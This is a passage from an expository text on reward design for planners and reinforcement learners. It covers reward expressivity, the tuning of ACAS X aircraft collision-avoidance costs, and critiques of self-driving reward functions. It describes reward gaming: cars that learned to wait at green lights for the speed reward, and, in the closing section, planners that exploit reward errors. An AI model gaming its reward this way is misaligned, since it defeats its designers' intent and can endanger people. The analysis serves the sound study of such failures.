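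These results are consistent with the finding that a large enough crash penalty leads to the same policy as putting success first, because that finding concerns only the best policy, while Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly. When policies can choose actions at random, two policies can differ arbitrarily little in crash probability and still differ noticeably in travel time, so no finite penalty always ranks the safer one higher. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because algorithms for complex problems rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. This matters less for an exact planner, which does find the best policy. They also show that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward, such as one that gives 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for all others.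 But a designer who can write that reward already knows the policy and doesn't need a planner.

Skalse and Abate's third class of goals, which they call modal, concerns what an agent could do and not only what it does. Defenders of the hypothesis have to account for goals such as "You should always be able to return to the start state." An ordinary reward depends on what happens, and a robot may never need to return. Skalse and Abate prove that an equivalent reward exists for any one environment, but that no single reward works in every environment unless the modal part of the goal makes no real difference.

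The defenders reply that the state can also record whether the robot can still get back, so that a reward can penalise states from which it can't. Skalse and Abate object that this takes a lot of work and detailed knowledge of the environment, which a learner is supposed to do without. A planner has that knowledge from the start, since it can compute from the transition probabilities which states allow a return. The reply therefore seems largely successful for planning, although the designer has to recompute which states allow a return whenever the environment changes.

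Adding information to the state helps less when the goal involves risk. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if the state records the first reward, in which case an ordinary reward can make this policy optimal. But no reward can rank every policy by mean and variance, because mixing two policies averages their expected returns but not their variances.

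A limit on average harm is harder still, because a record of one run contains nothing about the others. McMahan's budgets can address this by adding the agent's remaining budget to its state and having its actions divide that budget among possible futures. The planner then maximises an ordinary sum of task rewards again. The designer still has to state the limit separately, because it determines which actions are available and isn't part of the reward.

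## Aircraft collision avoidance as a working case

Aircraft collision avoidance engineers have taken a single sum of costs from a research report to an international standard. The older Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), gives the same kind of instruction, called an advisory, but an MDP planner works out beforehand which advisory to give.

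### From hand-written rules to a computed table

Congress made TCAS compulsory on large airliners after collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed 226 people. Its rules project both aircraft forward in straight lines. If the aircraft would pass too close, the rules compare a standard climb with a standard descent and generally pick the one that leaves more room. Many other rules deal with sensor errors and unexpected behaviour, and changing one can upset others. The update to Version 7.1 changed little but took nearly six years.

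In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. One crew obeyed a controller and descended although TCAS had told them to climb, while the other crew descended as TCAS instructed. Kochenderfer and colleagues say that reversing the second aircraft's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the rules didn't allow it.

*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010), from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, proposed that engineers agree on models and costs and let a computer derive the rules. *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes* (Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues) explored the same approach for drones, to avoid writing new rules for every combination of sensor and aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had begun formal research in 2009 on the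 successor to TCAS that became ACAS X.

### States, advisories and pilots

A Lincoln Laboratory report by Kochenderfer (2011) describes an early version in detail. Its state has five variables: the relative altitude of the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest horizontally, and the advisory in force, including how long the pilot will take to respond. A grid over these variables has 8.7 million states. The system can issue no advisory or advise the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. It can later withdraw the advisory, strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse its direction.

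The simplest pilot model assumes that the pilot responds exactly five seconds after the first advisory and three seconds after any later one. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that real pilots deviate from such a model, which can reduce safety. A later model gives the pilot a one-in-six chance of responding in each second after the first advisory and a one-in-four chance after any later one. The average delays stay the same, but the system must now infer from the aircraft's motion whether the pilot is responding.

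The planner stores the expected cost of every advisory in each state in a lookup table. In flight, the system estimates the state once a second. Because its sensors are noisy, it averages each advisory's costs over several possible states, weighted by probability, and picks the advisory with the lowest average. If the aircraft are probably safe but may be on a collision course, the average still includes the risk of collision, which a system that looked up only the most likely state would miss.

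Aircraft also turn, but these advisories affect only vertical motion. Kochenderfer therefore computes a second table that gives the probability of each possible time until the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally. Combining the two tables in flight takes about 500 megabytes of memory, whereas one table covering everything would take more than a terabyte.

### The price of an alert

The 2011 report gives these costs:

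| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First advisory | 0.01 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Kochenderfer says he chose the costs "somewhat arbitrarily" and kept the cost of an alert low compared with that of a near collision.

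By the same arithmetic as for the road vehicle, an alert is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than 0.01. If the alert always worked, the threshold would be a 1% probability of a near collision. If it removed only half the risk, the threshold would be 2%. The published alert costs vary by a factor of 100:

| Version | Alert cost | Required fall in probability | Most alerts accepted per near collision prevented |
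|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 report | 0.1 | 10 percentage points | 10 |
| 2011, two dimensions | 0.01 | 1 percentage point | 100 |
| 2011, three dimensions | 0.001 | 0.1 percentage points | 1,000 |

The small reward for not alerting raises these thresholds in the 2011 versions. A 20-second advisory loses 0.002 in reward, which raises the two-dimensional threshold to 1.2 percentage points. In three dimensions, the lost reward is twice the alert penalty, so the threshold triples to 0.3 percentage points. Kochenderfer later cut the reward to a hundredth of its size when he introduced the probabilistic pilot model.

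The system can also wait a second and decide again, so its choice depends on how much risk it removes by alerting now. In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.012 for a descend advisory, 0.013 for staying silent and 0.020 for a climb advisory. The alert itself accounts for 0.01 of the 0.012. The expected cost of staying silent includes the chance of having to alert later. The system told the pilot to descend and later strengthened the advisory, and the aircraft passed with 396 feet of vertical separation. In the same encounter, TCAS ordered a climb, reversed it ten seconds later, and left only 94 feet.

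An alert cost of 0.01 is very high if it represents only inconvenience. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) put the chance that a near collision is an actual collision below one in ten. Using the US transport department's value of a statistical life, a collision that killed 150 people would cost $2.1 billion, and a near collision up to $213 million. At 1% of that, one alert would cost up to $2.1 million, far more than the fuel and time for a short climb. The alert cost makes more sense if it also covers the effect of needless alerts on safety.

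### Why needless alerts are dangerous

In some situations, more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal procedures with no risk of collision. Pilots who receive many such alerts may stop trusting the system. Some operators switch off its advisories during approaches to parallel runways because the interruptions are so frequent, but they then lose its protection if another aircraft strays into their path. An unnecessary climb can also create a conflict with a third aircraft, and it adds to the work of pilots and controllers.

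The MDP covers less than a minute of one encounter, and its modeled pilot is just as likely to obey an alert after a hundred false alarms as after none. Without an alert cost, the reward would do little to discourage unnecessary alerts. The designers could in principle make the pilot's response depend on past alerts, but the state would then have to cover months of flying, so the alert cost serves as a rough substitute.

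The same problem is worse with reversals. A pilot who has just begun to climb may hesitate when told to descend, and the delay matters when the whole encounter lasts less than a minute.

### Policies that surprised engineers

When the engineers plotted the best action for each altitude difference and time to closest approach, they found a notch in the region where the system alerts. If the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude but still well apart, the planner waits. The other aircraft could end up above or below, so an early choice of direction may be wrong and lead to a reversal or a near collision. After a few seconds, the better direction is often clear, or the danger has passed. TCAS has no such delay, and according to Kochenderfer and colleagues, many people who had worked on TCAS for years found the notch surprising.

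The plots also show cases where an aircraft below the intruder should climb. If it is already climbing fast, it has no time to level off and pass underneath, so crossing the intruder's altitude early is safer.

The planner never alerts in the last five seconds if its model assumes that the pilot always takes exactly five seconds to respond, because an alert would then incur a penalty of 0.01 without changing the outcome. No one believes that assumption is exactly true, and if the model allows for a faster response, the planner alerts during those last five seconds too.

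In one of the probabilistic pilot models, a pilot who was descending and then received an order to descend faster would stop following any advisory three times out of four. The planner therefore never strengthened a descent in the encounters plotted. Kochenderfer also tried a larger model in which the pilot keeps following the old advisory until he responds to the new one. With the same costs, the planner began to strengthen descents. An engineer who saw only the first policy might have lowered the cost of strengthening to fix it, when it would have been better to change the pilot model.

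### The 2012 evaluation

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS using simulated encounters and replays of radar recordings. They report that ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% and alerts by 40%. The improvement was largest in two common situations where aircraft pass each other safely at different altitudes.

| Encounter | TCAS advisories | ACAS X advisories | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
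| 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 | −56% |
| 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 | −78% |
| Parallel approaches | 7,580 | 10,363 | +37% |

The paper also reports that ACAS X improves safety by 54%, which conflicts with the 47%. The underlying measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. It was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X. The risk with ACAS X is therefore 54% of the risk with TCAS, a reduction of 46%.

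Two other figures don't quite match the counts either. The paper gives the increase on parallel approaches as 38%, and its counts for all types of encounter imply that alerts fell by at most 34%. The 40% figure may come from a different set of encounters.

The system issued extra alerts on parallel approaches because the designers hadn't included these approaches in the model, so it treated two aircraft flying close together towards neighbouring runways as a threat. Raising the penalty for alerting everywhere would have reduced these alerts but weakened protection in other encounters. The engineers instead developed a variant, ACAS Xo, with a separate table that the crew can apply to one chosen aircraft while the standard table covers all others.

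### Tuning the costs

In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) describe nine rounds of tuning the initial costs over fifteen months. In each round, the team computed a new table, simulated millions of encounters and replayed more than 100,000 recorded ones. Experts compared the results with TCAS, examined individual encounters and ranked the behaviour they wanted changed. The team then adjusted the costs or added new ones.

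The first round produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter the system reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still didn't resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. An infinite penalty works here because the system can always avoid a second reversal, whereas no driving policy can rule out a crash. But with that penalty, the planner would choose a guaranteed near collision over a second reversal. By the last round, ACAS X reversed about two thirds less often than TCAS.

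The total number of alerts was a misleading measure of progress. The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS but issued more of the climb and descend orders that disrupt a flight most. The team therefore added a penalty that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current and ordered vertical speeds. The planner began to replace climbs and descents with milder advisories, such as levelling off, and the final version issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS. It strengthened its advisories 6% more often, because it now started with the mildest one that seemed safe.

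Holland and colleagues report a final risk ratio of 0.0148 for ACAS X, 59% lower than the 0.0360 for TCAS. More than half of the remaining risk came from near collisions that ACAS X itself caused, compared with 45% for TCAS. Reviewers generally give more attention to near collisions a system causes than to those it fails to prevent, but the published cost function assigns both a cost of 1.

Experts also had to decide how many extra alerts a gain in safety was worth. In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, Lepird (2015) asked aviation experts from around the world to choose between pairs of designs and inferred their priorities from the answers. Suppose design A produces 10 near collisions and 500 alerts in a set of simulations, and design B produces 12 near collisions and 300 alerts. If only these two totals matter, an expert who prefers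 A regards one near collision as worse than 100 alerts. Further choices narrow the estimate of how many alerts the expert would accept to avoid one near collision. Lepird reports that his method needed fewer answers than earlier methods and led to a design that suited the experts better.

These priorities concern simulation results, so the engineers still have to find MDP costs that produce the results the experts want. One trial took about 20 minutes on 512 computing nodes, so 5,000 trials would take ten weeks. Lepird used a surrogate model, a fast approximation fitted to past trials, to choose which costs to try next.

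The engineers adjust the MDP's costs until the simulations look right. If the MDP described real encounters perfectly, they could use the experts' priorities directly as costs. The 2010 report had already suggested choosing the alert cost to meet a safety target, which makes it a multiplier on a constraint, as in a constrained MDP. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the result depend heavily on the simulations, and the final costs can't be taken as a measure of what an alert is worth.

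### Tuning and testing on related models

An obvious objection is that a planner will do well in a test that shares its assumptions. Kochenderfer first tested the 2011 system on a million head-on encounters drawn from the same model that the planner had used. It had 3 near collisions, against 169 for TCAS. He then used an encounter model built from nine months of radar data, with a very different structure:

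| System | Alert cost | Near-collision probability | Alert probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | – | 1.13% | 92.9% |
| Standard planner | 0.01 | 0.088% | 93.2% |
| Robust planner | 0.01 | 0.030% | 96.3% |
| Robust planner | 0.1 | 0.29% | 83.1% |

The advantage over TCAS fell from 56-fold to 13-fold at the best of several settings, then to less than twofold in the 2012 evaluation. Part of that last drop probably came from a choice to alert less often. Even so, the first comparison greatly overstated the benefit a deployed system could offer.

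At every step, the robust planner assumes whichever of three levels of random aircraft motion gives the worst outcome. This reduced near collisions further but produced more alerts. With the higher alert cost, the planner had fewer near collisions and fewer alerts than TCAS. Kochenderfer describes the reduction in near collisions as tenfold, but his figures show a fourfold reduction.

Later tests also had weaknesses. The recorded encounters came from a programme that monitors TCAS alerts, so they tend to leave out cases where only ACAS X would alert. This makes ACAS X appear to alert less often than it does. The team also reported its final results on the kinds of data it had used for tuning, and its simulated pilots responded in the standard way. The estimates depend strongly on such choices. The risk ratio for TCAS fell from 0.0896 in the 2012 paper to 0.0360 in the 2013 paper, so most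 of the apparent improvement in ACAS X between the two papers can't be due to tuning.

Engineers have several ways to look for faults that ordinary simulation misses. Once the system's policy is fixed, dynamic programming can compute the probability of a near collision from all 8.7 million starting states in eight seconds. Kochenderfer estimates that random simulation would take 17 years. The calculation can also use a different model from the one used for planning. Katz and colleagues describe another method, adaptive stress testing, in which a reinforcement learner searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. ACAS X was one of its first applications.

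Formal verification covers every case that meets stated assumptions. Researchers who compressed the ACAS X tables into neural networks can check, for instance, that a network always gives an upward advisory when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. This kind of check can catch faults in the network, but not a poor cost function or an unrealistic pilot model, because the network could reproduce a flawed table perfectly.

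Test flights depend less on these models. The developers of ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS, flew 279 scripted encounters and found several performance problems. A nine-month trial in normal operations across the United States then led to changes in the traffic alerts that precede an advisory and in the software that tracks other aircraft. Neither change involved the penalties for climbing or descending, so tuning those penalties further would not have fixed the underlying problems. But test flights are too few to measure the risk of collision. Even ordinary simulation needs billions of encounters to measure a one-in-a-billion probability of failure, so engineers sample dangerous cases more often and correct for this afterwards.

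### Deployment and later variants

By October 2025, according to Katz and colleagues, ACAS X had become an accepted international standard, and the FAA had issued instructions for manufacturers of ACAS Xa and Xo. Regulators still required TCAS, and both systems will be in use for years, so they use the same method of coordination. When two aircraft each have a system, one system chooses first and sends the other a restriction, such as not to climb. ACAS X applies the restriction by adding a large penalty to the forbidden advisories when it reads the table. It uses similar penalties to block descents near the ground.

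ACAS Xu for large drones and ACAS sXu for small ones can also command turns, because many drones can't climb or descend as quickly as an airliner. Their designers computed a separate table for horizontal movement. ACAS Xr will extend the system to helicopters.

In January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., in the world's first mid-air collision involving a jet airliner in nine years. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS worked as intended and that the accident shows the need for ACAS Xr. If so, the problem was which encounters TCAS was designed to handle, and adjusting its alert threshold would not necessarily have fixed that.

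In response, congressional leaders announced a compromise bill in December 2026. It would require aircraft in crowded airspace to carry equipment that helps pilots locate others nearby, except on high-security missions, according to Associated Press' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). The equipment receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast, and Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, gives 2031 as the deadline for it. ACAS X can use these broadcasts to estimate its state more accurately, but with a receiver alone, the pilot still has to choose the manoeuvre.

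## Tests of reward functions written for self-driving cars

The ACAS X team spent fifteen months checking its costs against simulated and recorded encounters. Researchers who train self-driving cars by reinforcement learning have usually scrutinized their reward functions much less. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) examines such functions by calculating the return each one gives to a few simple trips. This doesn't require training a car, so the method applies to planners too.

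### Nineteen papers and eight checks

In "Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving", Knox et al. reviewed 19 papers, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They arbitrarily chose ten for close study and asked their authors for missing details. Only one of the ten papers had fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a run. A reader of the other nine couldn't have worked out what behaviour the reward favours.

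| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward favours a way of driving, not an outcome | 13 of 19 papers use shaping |
| 2. Preference order | The reward ranks two trips the opposite way from nearly everyone | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Driving scores above parking even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Trained cars repeat unwanted behaviour that raises their return | One mild case |
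| 5. Missing attributes | The reward omits an outcome that matters | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the learner does well | 8 of 8 |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

A reward function that fails any of the first five checks has a flaw, but the last three checks only give warnings. An earlier version of the study, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), also treated missing attributes as a warning. Whether attributes are missing depends on the researchers' own list of what matters, which includes fuel, wear, passenger experience and effects on people outside the car. They call the exercise highly subjective.

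### A crash halfway or a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway with one that never leaves its parking place. They assumed everyone would prefer the parked car. They excluded one of the ten rewards because collisions seemed impossible in its task, which left nine. The table gives the undiscounted returns.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Trip completed |
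|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, partly by imitation (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing game (2018) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Turning at a junction (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway (2019) | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| City driving with a motion planner (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
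| City driving from camera images (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |

Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher return than parking. In the 2017 CARLA reward, the car earns 1 per metre, so half of a one-kilometre trip adds 500, while total collision damage subtracts 0.00002. The 2018 city reward has larger penalties, 100 for hitting a vehicle and another 1,000 if the car spends a second in the oncoming lane. But the car earns 60 every tenth of a second at 60 km/h, so it makes up for both in less than two seconds of driving.

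Only the junction and crowd rewards pass. Both give a small negative reward per step and a large penalty for a collision, as in the road example, and neither rewards speed or distance. The paper lists the collision reward in the crowd task as −515.71, but its formula gives about −2,342, and only the second value leads to the reported result.

Nearly all the papers discounted rewards during training. Discounting wouldn't have helped the seven, because it shrinks a penalty incurred halfway along the route more than the rewards earned before it.

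### Kilometres per collision

The third check asks how often a car could crash before parking becomes the better choice. Suppose a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. Writing G for the return, driving and parking are equally good when

G(parked) = p · G(completed) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

which gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(completed) − G(crash)]

At this indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and the crashed trip adds another half. If a full trip has length L, then

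kilometres per collision = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] · L

For the junction reward, p is 9.1/10.9, or 0.835, which means about five completed trips per crash. The turn is 20 metres long, so this is 0.11 km per collision. For the crowd reward, p is 0.962 and the trip is 40 metres, which gives 1.02 km per collision. The other seven rewards have no indifference point, because even a guaranteed crash halfway through the trip has a higher return than parking.

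Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk teenager would crash. They took the US crash rate for 16 to 17 year olds, roughly one collision per 75,000 km, and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the extra risk from drunk driving. This gives roughly one collision per 2,000 km. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. Even under the strictest, the crowd reward, driving would still be worthwhile for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

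Human crash rates depend on what counts as a crash and where people drive. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites 800,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States, but 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco.

The reward figures also depend on assumptions. Knox and colleagues had to estimate speeds, and assumed a one-kilometre route when a paper gave too little information. They also ended the parked run in the crowd task after two minutes, although the original method doesn't treat running out of time as a real ending. A one-minute limit would give about 3.2 km instead of 1.02 km. They expected other reasonable assumptions to leave the overall pattern unchanged, which seems right given the 2,000-fold gap. They also say the racing reward shouldn't be judged by real-world safety standards.

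### The test applied to the ten-segment road

Suppose each segment of the road is one kilometre long and the vehicle can cancel the trip for −200. With a collision penalty of C = 1,000, a fast 10 km trip returns −10 if completed and −1,005 if it ends in a crash halfway. The crash is worse than cancelling, so the reward passes the second check. But the planner would prefer the fast trip to cancelling whenever the probability of completing it exceeds p = 805/995, or 0.809. At that threshold, the vehicle would average one collision every 47 km. To require 2,000 km per collision, the figure for a drunk teenage driver, C would have to be about 38,000.

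The result depends heavily on the penalty for not driving. If the penalty for cancelling is 20 instead of 200, the same C requires 990 km per collision. If the vehicle can't cancel and receives −1 for each step it stays parked, even the second check fails, as in the blocked lane.

The indifference point also doesn't predict how the planner will drive. With C = 1,000, the planner drives fast and crashes about once every 1,000 km, twice as often as the drunk teenager. Raising C to 1,200 makes it drive slowly and crash about once every 10,000 km, but the indifference point rises only from 47 to 58 km. The test measures the worst driving that still beats staying put, while the choice between fast and slow depends on how much safer each extra step makes the trip. The test is therefore most informative when the car can't drive well, such as in a snowstorm or early in training.

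### Whether a lenient penalty helps learning

One defence of these rewards is that a learner needs to practise. Early in training it crashes often, so if crashes carry a realistic penalty, it may learn to stay parked because that scores better than driving at its current skill, and so never improve.

Knox and colleagues answer that how lenient the penalty should be depends on how well the car currently drives, so leniency can't be part of a fixed description of the task. They suggest setting the true penalty at the level people would accept on real roads, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the true value as the car improves. A better starting policy would also help. An exact planner doesn't learn by practice, so the need to help it learn can't justify a smaller penalty.

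### Shaping and trial and error

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping rewards, and another two arguably did. These rewards encouraged habits such as staying near the lane centre, steering straight and overtaking. The motorway reward, for example, subtracted 0.25 for every lane change, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. The racing-game researchers noted that their cars took poor lines because the reward kept them near the centre of the track.

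Some forms of reward shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, but none claimed this guarantee or separated the shaping from the true reward. Most also reported other measures instead of the return, so a reader can't tell whether a collision came from poor learning or from a reward that made the collision worthwhile.

The designers of the rewards in eight papers described their process, and all had used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained a car, looked at how it drove and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes, and they think this is because the designers would have noticed and removed them. But the final weights may suit only the algorithm, training time and roads used for tuning. Knox and colleagues accept tuning when it changes only a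 separate shaping reward, or when a car's behaviour teaches the designer something about what the task requires.

To avoid arbitrary weights, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, using the value of a statistical life for deaths. They knew of no one who had trained a self-driving car this way.

### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested whether a reward can suit one learner and fail with another. They used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An animal has 200 steps, becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step, and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

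They trained learners on 5,196 such functions, ten times each, and ranked the functions by the true score earned during training. They then changed the discount factor or learning rate and ranked the functions again. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. In a second experiment with 107 functions and four learning algorithms, the correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

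Averages over ten runs are noisy, and noise also pushes these correlations towards zero. Booth and colleagues therefore repeated the most extreme cases. One reward function had averaged 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a smaller but still large gap. With 1,000 runs per setting, another reward function scored about seven times as much with a discount factor of 0.8 as with 0.99.

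Thirty people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning also had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts, 15 had overfitted, meaning that a reward they had rejected scored much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is broad, because for someone who tried four rewards it covers nine comparisons (three rejected rewards with three algorithms), and a much worse score in any one of them counts as overfitting.

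The other main finding matters more for planners. For 53% of participants, the best policy under the reward they submitted failed at the task in at least some layouts. Booth and colleagues computed these policies themselves, so the learner's quality did not affect the result. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate, and most of the 30 had rated how good each state was without considering how the rewards would add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand by the water and drink for ever, earning 0.3 per step, although the order of the values looks sensible. Walking to the food risks thirst on the way.

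The study covers one toy task, and its participants had only an hour. But the task was far simpler than driving, and 97% of participants added shaping even though the true score would have worked as a reward with every available algorithm.

### A simpler driving reward

More recent designs address some of these faults. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) started from a popular reward called Roach, which adds up terms for the right speed, position and heading. The right speed at a red light is zero, so a waiting car collects the full speed reward without any risk. Some cars therefore learned to wait at green lights until they turned red.

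CaRL replaces the sum with a product. On each step the car receives

r = (percentage of the route completed) × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Each factor p is 1 if the car obeys a rule and lower if it doesn't. For example, the factor for speeding falls from 1 to 0 as the car goes from 0 to 8 km/h over the limit. The run ends if the car collides, runs a red light or leaves the road. T is 1 if the car collides or runs a red light, and 0 otherwise. Since a route contains only 100 percentage points, the car can't collect unlimited reward by waiting or circling. The risk-aware reward of Abouelazm and colleagues, from the same year, adds terms instead.

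The comparison with Roach also supports Booth and colleagues. The table gives average driving scores out of 100, which combine route completion with penalties for violations. Only the reward and the number of samples per learning update differ.

| Reward | 256 samples per update | 1,024 samples per update |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

A researcher who tested only the smaller setting would have rejected the better reward. CaRL's final score was 64, compared with 22 for the original Roach system, but CaRL trained on 300 million samples and Roach on 10 million. The difference was 4 points when each reward was tested at its better setting with similar amounts of data, so the simple reward helped mainly by making the larger training run possible.

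CaRL removes the waiting loophole and most of the weights that designers had to balance against each other. It fails the second check because a car that crashes halfway earns 49, while a parked car earns 0. On a one-kilometre route, the first ten metres offset the crash penalty, T = 1. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that an agent early in training wouldn't be punished for setting off, which is the same argument for leniency. The main deterrent to crashing is losing the reward for the rest of the route, which shrinks as the car nears its destination, as in MetaDrive.

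The reward also retains some shaping through a factor that falls from 1 at the lane centre to 0 at the lane marking, because without it the car ignored lanes. Progress is an imperfect measure too. Knox and colleagues point out that a service that always drops passengers halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but that most people would prefer the second.

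In nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, each run lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early. Cars rewarded only for progress during training drove aggressively, so Jaeger and colleagues gave 60 of the 100 available points for surviving. A car that stood still for the whole run would earn 60 points, and one that crashed halfway would earn about 50, so this version passes the second check. By the formula for p, however, driving scores higher than standing still even with nearly four crashes for every completed trip.

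They then adapted the reward to nuPlan's scoring formula and doubled the training data, which raised the score by about 2.5 points. In early tests, the adapted reward made driving in CARLA worse, so they don't recommend it for general use.

### Self-play with adjustable weights

Another approach is to train one policy with many sets of reward weights. In self-play, many copies of a policy drive among each other in simulation. With reward conditioning, the policy also receives the reward weights as an input, and these vary during training, so it learns to drive in many styles. Engineers can then choose the weights after training by comparing crash rates and travel times, without retraining the policy for each set.

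The best-known example is Gigaflow, whose cars reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow with other software. The reward weights changed driving styles as intended, but the cars didn't match Gigaflow's performance. Gigaflow's figure is hard to compare with human crash rates because, as *TerraZero* (2026) notes, Gigaflow trained its cars only on synthetic maps where all vehicles moved in the same way.

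Adjustable weights reduce the need for trial and error, but they don't add an attribute that the reward function lacks. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may behave in ways that human drivers can't predict. When a policy trains with copies of itself, the copies can coordinate through habits that no person shares, and a reward for progress and safety doesn't penalise those habits. SPACeR therefore adds a reward for driving the way a model of human traffic would.

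### Scoring a reward against people's judgments

Researchers have also begun to automate the search for rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites several methods in which language models write and revise reward functions. An automated search can try far more candidates than a person can, so overfitting is more likely unless researchers judge the results by something other than the learner's performance.

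Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, offer such a judge. People compare pairs of trips, or of gambles between trips, and the reward function ranks the same pairs by expected return. If there are no ties, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

The measure ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. It can be computed without training runs or a known true reward, and it doesn't change when the reward is rescaled or modified by shaping that preserves the optimal policy.

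In one driving example, a completed trip has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that completes 90% of trips and crashes on the rest has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above parking. These four options form six pairs. Someone who would rather leave the car parked than accept a 10% crash risk disagrees with the reward function's ranking of one pair and agrees on the other five. Subtracting disagreements from agreements and dividing by the number of pairs gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

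Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners who had to choose between rewards for the hungry and thirsty animal. The practitioners chose rewards that led to good policies 41% more often when they had the coefficient, and 82% preferred having it. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small and the task is again a toy one. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the idea from tuning rewards to learning them.

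The coefficient turns the second and third checks into a number that a designer can compute before training. But it counts every disagreement equally, so ranking a crash above a parked car lowers the coefficient no more than a mistake about comfort does. It also depends on which comparisons people make. In the driving example, lowering the return of a crash below −90 raises the coefficient to its maximum of 1. If the same person also refuses a 1% crash risk, the return of a crash has to be below −990, but the coefficient reflects this only if the comparisons include that risk.

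## When the planner exploits an error in the reward

People who check a reward function compare a few trips, but a planner compares every policy its model allows. If a mistake in the reward gives a harmful policy the highest return, the planner will choose that policy. Researchers call this reward hacking. The proxy is the reward that the designer wrote, and the true reward is the one that would rank policies as the designer does.

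### When two rewards disagree

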